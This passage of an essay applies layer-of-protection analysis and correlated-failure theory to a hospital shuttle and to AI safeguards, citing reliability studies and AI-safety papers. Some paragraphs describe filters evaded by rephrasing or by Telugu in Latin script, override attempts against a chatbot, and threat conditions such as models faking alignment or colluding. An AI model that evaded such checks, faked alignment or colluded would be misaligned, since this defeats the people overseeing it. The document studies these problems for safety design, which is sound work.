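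This division of labour is attractive for learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby would use them for control and limitation in a self-driving car, where good average behaviour is valuable, and base the safety claim on a conventional emergency system. This approach works less well if the conventional system cannot detect the danger, or if stopping is itself dangerous.

### Counting layers

Chemical engineers have made the idea of a layer more exact. In layer-of-protection analysis, a method that the American Center for Chemical Process Safety set out in a 2001 book, analysts take one accident scenario at a time and ask which safeguards deserve credit in it. A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer if it passes three tests:

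- It is effective: when it works as designed, it detects the condition in time and acts strongly enough to prevent or limit the harm.
- It is independent: it still works after the event that started the scenario, and after the failure of any other layer that the analyst has counted.
- It is auditable: somebody can check, through tests, inspections and records, that it performs as claimed.

Each layer that passes has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. The analyst multiplies:

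accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

For the shuttle, the initiating event is a person stepping into its path. Suppose this happens 10 times a year. The planner fails to yield in 1 of 100 cases, which leaves 0.1 a year, or one in ten years. The guard, here the lidar program, fails in 1 of 100 of those, leaving 0.001 collisions a year. Low speed and a soft front mean that only 1 collision in 10 causes serious injury:

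10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.0001 serious injuries a year

That is one serious injury every 10,000 years for this shuttle. A thousand such shuttles, each on a similar campus, would seriously injure someone about every ten years.

The planner and guard together fail in 1 of 10,000 cases, although neither is nearly that reliable alone. According to the IAEA, if a plant has several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, and its failures are common enough for engineers to measure. Showing that a single safeguard fails no more than once in 10,000 demands would take far more testing. This advantage disappears if the layers are not independent, because the guard must be just as reliable in the cases where the planner has already failed, and those may be unusually difficult.

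The effectiveness test also casts doubt on the guard's failure rate of 1 in 100. The shuttle needs about eight metres to stop from 20 km/h, so that rate is possible only if almost nobody whom the planner misses appears closer than that. If 1 in 5 of them do, the guard fails in at least 1 of 5 cases however good its lidar is. That means at least 0.002 serious injuries a year, twenty times the original estimate. The hospital could reduce the risk more by moving the ambulance bay or lowering the speed limit beside it than by improving the lidar.

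### Which AI safeguards qualify

Developers often list an AI system's safeguards as layers. The shuttle has each common kind of safeguard, and the same patient stepping onto the road is a fair test of them.

Training for safe behaviour does not count as a separate layer. Training the perception system to recognise wheelchair users should reduce the planner's failures, and it belongs at level 1 of the nuclear scheme. But the planner's failure figure of 1 in 100 already includes this benefit, so adding a layer for the training would count it twice. A chatbot's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is not a separate layer either, because it fails when the model fails. Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2024 that the company and national safety frameworks they had examined relied on adjustments to the model for mitigation, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. Training can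 still be the most valuable safety work anyone does on the shuttle.

An input check tests whether the incoming data are fit to use. A separate sensor that detects fog and slows the shuttle could qualify as a layer against driving blind in fog, but it does not protect the patient on a clear morning. The perception network's own confidence score is already a weak alarm, and a check based on it would probably also fail the independence test.

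The shuttle's output filter blocks any command from the planner that would drive the shuttle into an object in the local model. If perception has left the patient out of that model, the filter won't block a command that would hit the patient. The filter therefore counts as a layer against planning errors but not against perception errors. A filter on a chatbot's answers has a better claim to independence if a different team built it using a different method. But people can often rephrase dangerous content to get past it, so its failure rate on typical test questions may greatly understate how often it fails in use.

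A second perception model, with its own sensors and training data, comes closer to qualifying as a layer. It can be effective, and testers can record how often it misses people and count the people whom both models miss. But the two models may not fail independently, because the same blanket or low sun may cause errors in both. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but they see no feasible way to prove that the failures are independent. The analyst can give the second model some credit, though less than its own test results suggest.

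The remote supervisor fails the effectiveness test because the shuttle reaches the patient before the supervisor can react. The IAEA applies similar reasoning to reactor operators. Reactor designers must provide automatic action if a response has to be prompt, and may rely on operators only if there is enough time and an adequate procedure. The supervisor could count as a layer in a slower scenario, such as a shuttle stalled across the ambulance entrance, provided the hospital runs drills to find out how quickly supervisors notice.

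The speed limit is the simplest safeguard and one of the best. It is effective because it shortens the stopping distance and reduces the force of an impact. Anyone can audit it with a radar gun. Whether it is independent of the planner depends on how the engineers enforce it. A limiter in the motor's electronics works even if the planner commands 40 km/h, but a limit in the planner's own code may fail along with the planner. The analyst must also avoid counting the limit twice, since the 1 in 10 figure for low speed and a soft front already includes it.

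In the patient's scenario, a motor speed limiter gets full credit, as does the lidar guard where there is room to stop. The second model gets partial credit. The system could be advertised as having six layers of protection, but only these three get any credit here, and the list would change for a different accident.

### Nuclear regulators and AI

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They base the care an application needs on how serious the consequences would be if the AI failed and how much autonomy it has. A program that moves control rods by itself therefore needs much more care than one that suggests when to replace a pump and leaves the decision to an engineer. The regulators also expect established principles of nuclear engineering to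 remain useful for systems that contain AI.

Those principles already restrict where a learned component can be used. Under the IAEA's design standard, designers should preferably use equipment with a proven record in equivalent applications. A designer who introduces an unproven feature must demonstrate its safety through research, performance tests with specific acceptance criteria, or experience from other relevant uses. The operator must then monitor the feature in service. These requirements are not specific to AI, but few learned components would have a proven record in a reactor.

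The IAEA also lists software reliability and common-cause effects among the things that probabilistic methods handle badly, and asks designers to limit their influence on safety. The easiest place for AI is therefore at levels 1 and 2, for example to spot a worn bearing early. At level 3 it would need a safety claim that nobody yet knows how to support. This is an inference from general rules, and a regulator could still accept a learned component at level 3 if a conventional system could do the same job without it.

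### Complexity, hidden faults and false comfort

Added layers can cause accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers who put a fire-suppression system into an aircraft's electronics bay then have to consider the hazards of that system failing. Likewise, when the shuttle's guard brakes needlessly for steam from the laundry vent, a standing passenger may fall.

As a rough estimate from the base figures, the shuttle would cause 10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.01 serious injuries a year without the guard. The guard reduces this to 0.0001, preventing 0.0099 serious injuries a year. If one needless stop in 10,000 seriously injures a passenger, 99 needless stops a year would cancel that benefit. That is slightly fewer than two a week, and a badly tuned guard could easily make more.

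The objection is sound, but it applies more to badly matched layers than to layers in general. The hospital can move the steam vent or require passengers to sit. The planner can keep a wider distance from unclear objects so that the guard rarely has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers must therefore design the layers together while keeping them different. They also want any additional mechanism to loosen the connections within a system, so that trouble in one part does not spread. By that standard, a sixth or seventh layer may well be a mistake.

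Layers also hide faults. When a part breaks in a layered system, another safeguard compensates and the staff may not notice, whereas in an ordinary machine the fault would soon cause visible trouble. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called this the fallacy of defence in depth. The shuttle's guard is needed only once in ten years, when the planner misses a person, so its lidar cable could break and stay broken for several years.

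Suppose the guard breaks silently once in ten years on average. If the hospital tests it once a year, each break goes unnoticed for about six months, so the guard is out of action 5 per cent of the time. That alone is five times the claimed 1 in 100. With monthly tests, the share falls to about 0.4 per cent. The nuclear industry also answers Rasmussen with testing. The IAEA lists testability among the design principles for safety systems and requires regular testing and inspection. The hospital can also treat every intervention by the guard as a failure of the planner and investigate it, even if nobody was hurt. Regular tests are much better at finding broken cables than gaps in training data, because the test scenes may have the same gaps.

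The last objection is that developers who know a guard exists may take less care and stop improving perception, just as drivers may take less care when they trust their better brakes. If the planner's failure rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 as a result, serious injuries rise tenfold, to 0.001 a year, while everyone still believes the original figure.

Nuclear rules address part of this problem. Under the IAEA's standard, having several levels does not justify running a plant while one is missing, and operators must justify any relaxation for a specific mode of operation. Accident management also must not be used to excuse design deficiencies at earlier levels. A hospital could adopt the same policy and keep the shuttle parked whenever the guard is out of order. A slow decline in the planner would be harder to stop. Somebody would have to measure the planner's failures separately and have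 the authority to withdraw the shuttle when they rise, even if the guard caught every one that year.

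## When layers fail together

The estimate of one serious injury in 10,000 years assumes that the shuttle's planner and guard fail together in only 1 of 10,000 cases. Nobody measured this joint failure rate. It comes from multiplying two failure rates of 1 in 100, which is valid only if the two layers fail independently.

### The multiplication argument

The calculation has three premises and a conclusion:

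1. When a person steps into the shuttle's path, the planner fails to yield with probability 0.01.
2. In the same situations, the guard fails to brake with probability 0.01.
3. The two failures are independent, so the guard is no more likely to fail when the planner has failed.
4. The planner and the guard therefore both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The hospital can check the first two premises with a few thousand staged crossings. The third is much weaker. Probability theory guarantees only that

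P(both fail) = P(planner fails) × P(guard fails, given that the planner has failed)

The third premise replaces the last factor, which nobody knows, with the guard's overall failure rate. If the guard misses half of the people whom the planner misses, the joint probability is 0.005, fifty times the estimate, and the first two premises can still be true.

The possible error from assuming that layers fail independently grows with every added layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a hypothetical case of ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together once in 10 cases, as often as a single technique would.

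The habit of multiplying failure probabilities comes from hardware engineering, where it often works because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, an account of a NASA-led experiment, warns that the benefit of redundancy does not carry over directly to software, where it depends on whether two designs fail on the same inputs.

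Testing cannot show that layers fail independently when the required reliability is very high. If two layers are supposed to fail together only once in a billion hours, testers would have to run them for billions of hours to check. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify independence in this range, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

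### A shared camera

Suppose the shuttle's supplier saves money by removing the guard's lidar and connecting the guard to the planner's camera. A smear on the lens can now blind both layers. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several layers fail.

Reliability engineers often estimate such failures with the beta-factor model. For two layers that each fail with probability p, β is the fraction of those failures that come from shared causes. The rest are treated as independent:

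P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. The shuttle then causes 10 × 0.00108 × 1/10 = 0.00108 serious injuries a year, about eleven times the original estimate. A thousand such shuttles would seriously injure someone about once a year instead of once in ten years.

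More than 90% of this figure comes from the shared camera, so adding a third layer on the same camera would lower the joint failure probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Separating the two existing layers until β is 0.01 would lower it to about 0.0002.

The model's weak point is its value for β. Engineers can estimate β for valves and relays from records of past breakdowns, but a new pair of perception systems has no such record, so the 0.1 is a guess. If the true value is 0.5, joint failures are nearly five times as common as they would be at 0.1. Restoring the guard's lidar would remove the shared lens, but β would not necessarily fall to zero, because both layers would still have to deal with the same scenes.

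### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Separately built programs can fail together even if they share no parts and their builders never speak to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model that explains why. Imagine all the versions of a program that competent teams might write from one specification. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the share of those versions that fail on it. Two teams working separately are like two random draws from this pool, so both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the system meets, this gives

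P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two versions' failure probabilities, which is how often both would fail if their failures were independent. The second term, the variance of the difficulty, is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, two versions fail together more often than independence would imply.

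Suppose 98 of every 100 people cross the road in scenes that every perception system handles. The other 2 cross in hard scenes, perhaps in a wheelchair under a blanket with the sun low behind them, and each system has a 50% chance of missing them. Each system then misses 1 person in 100 overall. If two systems fail independently within the hard scenes, both miss a quarter of the people there. That is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 of all crossings, fifty times the 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

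Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input can now have one difficulty for method A and another for method B. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives the result as

P(both fail) = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

where pfd is each version's overall probability of failure on demand. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be negative. If a camera failed only in low sun, a lidar failed only on dark coats that reflect little laser light, and nobody in a dark coat ever crossed in low sun, the two would never fail together. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, points out that forced diversity can therefore in theory do better than independence.

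Nobody should count on a negative covariance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats one as unlikely, although it adds that the Eckhardt–Lee result is the worst case. Rushby notes that the difficulties and their covariance are hard to estimate, and that the same problem arises when one component does the work and another monitors it, as with the planner and guard.

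### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Multi-version, or N-version, programming runs several such programs and accepts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

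Each program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out mistakes that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

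Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one student forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Each common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching is unlikely to explain them. The student with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with others.

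The strongest critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment were Algirdas Avizienis, whose definitions of fault, error and failure appear earlier, and his former students at UCLA. They argued that it was a casual classroom exercise rather than proper N-version programming, and that the problem was too small and the programs were tested too little. In the critics' own experiment, six versions contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

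Knight and Leveson replied around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team tested independence statistically. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. The NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, led to the same conclusion as theirs, and one of the critics was on the team that analysed it.

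Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of independence. But neither side showed how much a stricter development process would reduce coincident failures, and small student programs may be a poor guide to a large industrial one. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used.

Their figures also show that diversity helped. On average, a single program failed on 700 in every million inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 40, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed only once or twice in a million inputs, an improvement of several hundredfold.

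Interest in the method has revived because language models can now write code cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. But if one model writes all the versions, they probably share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Shared errors in learned components

Developers of learned components use diversity too. In an ensemble, several neural networks handle the same task and a rule combines their answers. Developers can vary the networks' structure, training data or training goal, but they often draw on the same public data. If every data set leaves out a certain kind of person, every network will have difficulty with people of that kind.

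Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, advise developers of self-driving vehicles not to assume that failures are independent, and to estimate the correlation from experiments where they can. They cite 1990s work on character recognition, which found that it matters whether two networks make the same mistake or different ones. If one network reads a 7 as a 1 and the other reads it as a 4, the disagreement reveals a problem, but the error goes unnoticed if both read it as a 1.

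An experimental vehicle built from a golf cart measured distance with a stereo camera and a lidar. Two channels cannot produce a majority when they disagree, so the engineers trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a check. On a second experimental vehicle, a radio-controlled car, one network decided whether the track ahead was straight or curved and then passed the steering to one of two specialist networks. In early tests this worked better than a single network, but both specialists depended on the first network, which sometimes chose the wrong one.

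The largest studies of shared errors concern language models, because researchers can cheaply put the same questions to hundreds of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used three datasets, covering 349, 71 and 20 models. For the two larger datasets, the researchers measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so on 97 per cent of such questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87 per cent, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

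The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A developer who uses the two most accurate models, one to do a task and one to check it, may therefore get less protection from the checker than its accuracy suggests. Accurate models can still be a good choice because they make fewer mistakes in total. The questions they still get wrong are probably the hard ones, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

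*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested what happens when models vote. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The researchers attribute this gap to correlated errors. Part of it must come from weaker models outvoting the best one, but if the errors had been independent, even a vote of mediocre models would have done very well.

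All 15 models were wrong on the same 1.6 per cent of the questions. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on only about 3 questions in 100,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

Studies also differ in what they count as a shared failure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes five answers to the same science question from each of two models and forms all 25 cross-model pairs. It discards the pairs in which both answers are right and measures the share of the rest in which both models give the same wrong answer. If 20 pairs remain and 8 of them match, the score is 0.4. Pairs in which only one model is right lower this score, whereas a measure based only on joint errors leaves them out. Whether the wrong answers match matters less for the shuttle, because neither layer brakes if perception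 records a patient as a trolley and the guard records her as a shadow.

These percentages come from exam questions, not camera images, so none of them can serve as a β for the shuttle. But they do show that two models bought from different companies can make the same errors. This is a problem for a proposal in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020). The paper suggests that car makers might treat the simultaneous failure of three or more redundant learned components as a fault that needs no further safeguard, provided the components work independently. Each component would have a different model, training data and team. Those are sensible ways to seek diversity, but the makers would still have to show that they had achieved it.

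### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under the wheels of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi then dragged her for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby use the crash to explain why they see no strong reason to believe that diverse perception systems fail independently. They doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

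In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the scene probably has a difficulty close to 1. A second perception network from another supplier might well have failed too, because its developers were no more likely to have thought of such a scene. Bloomfield and Rushby expect training data to include other objects going under the wheels, such as traffic cones, so any network has to generalise from a cone to a person. They add that rare, difficult scenes do not seem to run out as developers collect more of them.

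For the hospital's shuttle, a contact sensor under the bumper might help more than another camera. It would detect that something is touching the underside without recognising what it is. Packed leaves or a high kerb could make it fail, but probably on different occasions from the camera.

### Defence in depth at AI companies

Developers of general-purpose AI also say they rely on defence in depth. Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. Foom, which interviewed Dung, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft have also published such intentions.

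*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with invented rates. A user tries to override a chatbot's instructions. The model refuses 60 per cent of such attempts, a filter on incoming messages catches 70 per cent, and a filter on answers catches 50 per cent. If the layers miss attacks independently, 6 per cent get through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06).

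The paper gives two examples of how layers can fail together. A judge model from the same family as the chatbot may be vulnerable to the same trick, and two filters trained on English may both fail on Telugu written in Latin letters. In the second case, if neither filter catches anything and the model refuses as often as before, 40 per cent of attacks get through.

Dung and Mai ask a broader question about alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. They take seven techniques and consider whether each could fail under seven conditions:

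- Developers cannot or will not pay the "safety tax", the cost of safety in money or performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models begin early in training to fake agreement with their developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training, for instance on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
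- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Method | Conditions under which it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
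| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The model explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

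Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure conditions because they depend on the same training process. They also take the fewest resources to use. They would hardly count as three layers under the tests for protection layers, since all of them change the same model. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because only dangerous generalisation threatens both, but nobody has shown that the two work well together.

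Dung and Mai assigned the marks by theoretical argument rather than measurement, and they call their analysis exploratory. A mark means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition, so two techniques with the same mark might fail together in half of cases or in one in a thousand. Some marks are also uncertain. The table shows iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the accompanying text says it may be prone to both.

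The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which a developer could count as further layers. Foom's summary that the companies' techniques do not satisfy defence in depth is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Dung and Mai still give good reason to ask a company that claims several layers what conditions would make all of them fail.

A reader of Foom's article objected that correlations between failures hardly matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. But the adversary still has to defeat every layer at once, which is usually harder if the layers have different weaknesses.

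Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of existing ones. Suppose the existing technique fails 1 time in 100. Adding a technique that fails 1 time in 10, independently of the first, reduces joint failures to 1 in 1,000. If the added technique instead fails 1 time in 100, but always on the same occasions as the first, joint failures stay at 1 in 100.

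### Diversity without full independence

A second layer is still useful even with the shared camera. Adding the guard reduces failures from 0.01 to 0.00108, or about ninefold, though the hospital would be wrong to claim a hundredfold reduction.

The shuttle also has an advantage over the models that voted on Colombian law. When only one model is right, somebody has to know which one in order to use its answer. The shuttle's guard can brake whenever either channel detects a person, without determining which channel is right. This works only where stopping is safe, and it makes needless stops more frequent, since either channel can cause one.

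Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can also test for a modest degree of independence. Suppose the hospital stages 10,000 crossings and the planner fails in 100. If the failures are independent, the guard should miss about 1 of those 100 people. If β is 0.1, it should miss about 11, which is easy to distinguish from 1. If the guard misses none, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than 3 per cent of such people, and can claim a joint failure probability of about 0.0003. That is three times the figure from multiplication, but the test results support it. The claim covers only scenes like the staged ones. If the test designer overlooked blankets, the tests would omit them for both layers.

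### A channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified without assuming that failures are independent. Either of two channels can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and surely contains faults, but its failure rate is known. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain none.

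Rushby calls software perfect in this sense if it will never fail in operation, however long it runs. The standard is the set of critical safety claims, because a program can be correct by a flawed specification and still be dangerous. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but engineers can give a probability that it is not. The bound is then

P(system fails) ≤ pfd(A) × P(B is not perfect)

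The system can fail only if B is imperfect, and for that case the bound uses the worst possibility, which is that B fails every time A does. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about the program, so it does not change with the difficulty of the scene in front of the shuttle. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, even though two failure rates cannot be multiplied.

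Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that the lidar guard's program is perfect. If the planner fails in 1 of 100 cases, the probability that both fail is at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. To lower that bound to the original 0.0001, they would need to be 99 per cent confident.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) restricts the result to special cases in which B is simple enough. The lidar program may qualify, since it only has to brake for any solid object within a set distance. A second neural network does not qualify, because its developers already know it makes mistakes. The bound does not cover a broken cable or a patient who steps out too close for any brakes to stop the shuttle, so the hospital has to add those risks separately.

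## Guards, fallbacks and human supervisors around a learned component

Engineers can use Littlewood and Rushby's bound to claim safety credit for a simple channel that probably contains no faults. They can claim it for the shuttle's lidar program only if the program's own sensors detect the danger and it takes over from the planner while there is still room to stop.

### The Simplex pattern

Engineers often arrange such a takeover according to a pattern called Simplex. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and the motto "using simplicity to control complexity" to Lui Sha in 2001. The pattern has four elements:

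- The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody can verify it. In the shuttle this is the planner together with its learned perception.
- The simple controller does less, but engineers can verify it. The shuttle's simple controller brakes in a straight line until the vehicle stops.
- The monitor measures the state of the system, here the shuttle's speed and its distance from the nearest object ahead.
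- The switching rule determines which controller commands the brakes.

Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second. Each time, the planner proposes a command, and the monitor works out where the shuttle could be a tenth of a second later if it carried out the command. If the simple controller could still stop safely from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over at once. The monitor doesn't have to check whether the command is sensible, because a foolish command does no harm as long as the simple controller can recover from it.

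The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The monitor must switch to that controller before the system leaves the region. At 20 km/h the shuttle needs 7.9 metres to stop, including half a second's delay, and it covers almost 0.6 metres between checks. If an object is 8.3 metres ahead, the simple controller could still stop in time, so a monitor that checked only whether the shuttle could stop now would leave the planner in control. At the next check the object is 7.7 metres away and braking can no longer prevent a collision. The monitor must therefore switch at about 8.5 metres, the stopping distance plus the distance covered before the next check.

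That threshold is right only if the shuttle brakes as its engineers expect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may not work after a physical failure, which can change how the system responds to commands. Slippery ground has a similar effect. On wet leaves the shuttle needs about 13 metres to stop, so a monitor set to 8.5 metres acts more than four metres too late. The engineers can base the threshold on the worst braking they expect, or have the shuttle slow down whenever it measures poor grip.

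In traditional Simplex, the simple controller keeps control once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for neural controllers that can hand control back and retrain the network after a takeover. Handing control back is useful when the shuttle has stopped for a carrier bag that then blows away. If the same threshold is used for taking and returning control, control might flip back and forth several times a second, so the engineers need a wider margin for returning it. Retraining in service is harder to accept because the hospital's test results apply to the network as it was before retraining.

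### Checkers, fallbacks and the aviation standard

Some designs combine a doer that drives the vehicle, a checker that examines each of the doer's plans, and a fallback that takes over when the checker rejects one. Bloomfield and Rushby arrive at this arrangement by splitting a backup guard into a part that perceives and a part that acts. The shuttle's checker might compare the planned path with the lidar data. The fallback always holds a finished plan for stopping at the kerb, because there may be no time to compute one after the checker rejects the doer's plan.

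ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, turns the idea into an industry standard for unmanned aircraft. It applies to any "complex function", a function that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance practices, perhaps because it uses machine learning or because the manufacturer bought it ready-made. The designer surrounds this function with components that do meet those practices. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and one or more recovery functions can keep the aircraft safe. A switch passes on the output of whichever function the monitor has selected.

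The standard distinguishes the predefined bounds of acceptable behaviour from the threshold at which the monitor triggers. Crossing the bounds counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The threshold is derived from the bounds and leaves a margin for recovery. For the shuttle, contact with a person would cross the bounds, and the threshold is 8.5 metres.

Nagarajan and colleagues, writing while the 2021 edition was still in draft, explain that the surrounding components must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If a perception error could kill somebody, the guard therefore needs an assurance level that fits that danger. The guard is small enough for engineers to achieve this.

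The other rule is that every condition in which the complex function operates needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. Suppose the lidar cannot detect people more than six metres away on the slope behind the hospital kitchens. The shuttle can then go no faster than about 16 km/h there, the highest speed from which it can stop in time.

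ASTM also expects developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after the first certification with few changes to the approval. This may be the most attractive feature of the approach for developers who retrain a learned component every few months. This benefit depends on the guard actually covering the component's failures, because a retrained network may fail in ways that nobody considered when choosing the monitor.

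### A following-distance rule

A monitor needs an exact rule. One of the best known for road vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For a vehicle that follows another in the same lane, RSS gives the smallest gap that prevents a collision even if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

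d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- d is the minimum gap.
- v_r is the speed of the rear vehicle, here the shuttle.
- v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front.
- ρ is the time the rear vehicle takes to respond.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking it is sure to apply afterwards.
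- B is the hardest braking of which the front vehicle is capable.

The terms with ρ² and v_r ρ give the distance the shuttle covers before it reacts, assuming the worst case, that it is still accelerating. The fraction with b is the shuttle's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The fraction with B is the distance the front vehicle travels before it stops, which gives the shuttle that much more room to stop.

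Suppose the shuttle follows a laundry van and both travel at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a 1 m/s², b 3 m/s² and B 8 m/s². Then

d = 2.78 + 0.13 + 6.11 − 1.93 ≈ 7.1 metres

If the gap falls below 7.1 metres, the shuttle has half a second to respond and must then brake at 3 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Behind a parked van, where v_f is zero, the shuttle needs 9.0 metres. This is about a metre more than the stopping distance in the earlier examples, because RSS allows for a shuttle that is accelerating when the danger appears.

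The rule's precision can hide how much the required gap depends on the values people chose. On wet leaves, with b at 1.5 m/s², the gap grows to 13.2 metres. If the engineers assume that vans never brake harder than 5 m/s², it shrinks to 5.9 metres, although nothing on the road has changed. RSS is also meant only to stop a vehicle from causing accidents, so a stationary shuttle can comply with the rules and still be hit by a reversing van.

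### A faulty picture of the world

The RSS monitor takes the gap and the van's speed from the local model. If perception has missed the van, the local model shows an empty road, and the monitor approves full speed. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize RSS for this, along with two similar proposals, a "safety force field" and a program that checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law. All three can catch a plan that is unsafe according to the local model, but they can't detect that the model itself is wrong.

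The unmanned aircraft confined to a block of airspace avoids this problem, because its guard needs only conventional navigation to find the edge and conventional guidance to turn back. But the safety claim assumes that the block contains nobody the aircraft could hurt. A car in traffic has no such fixed edge, because the places it must not enter change as other people move.

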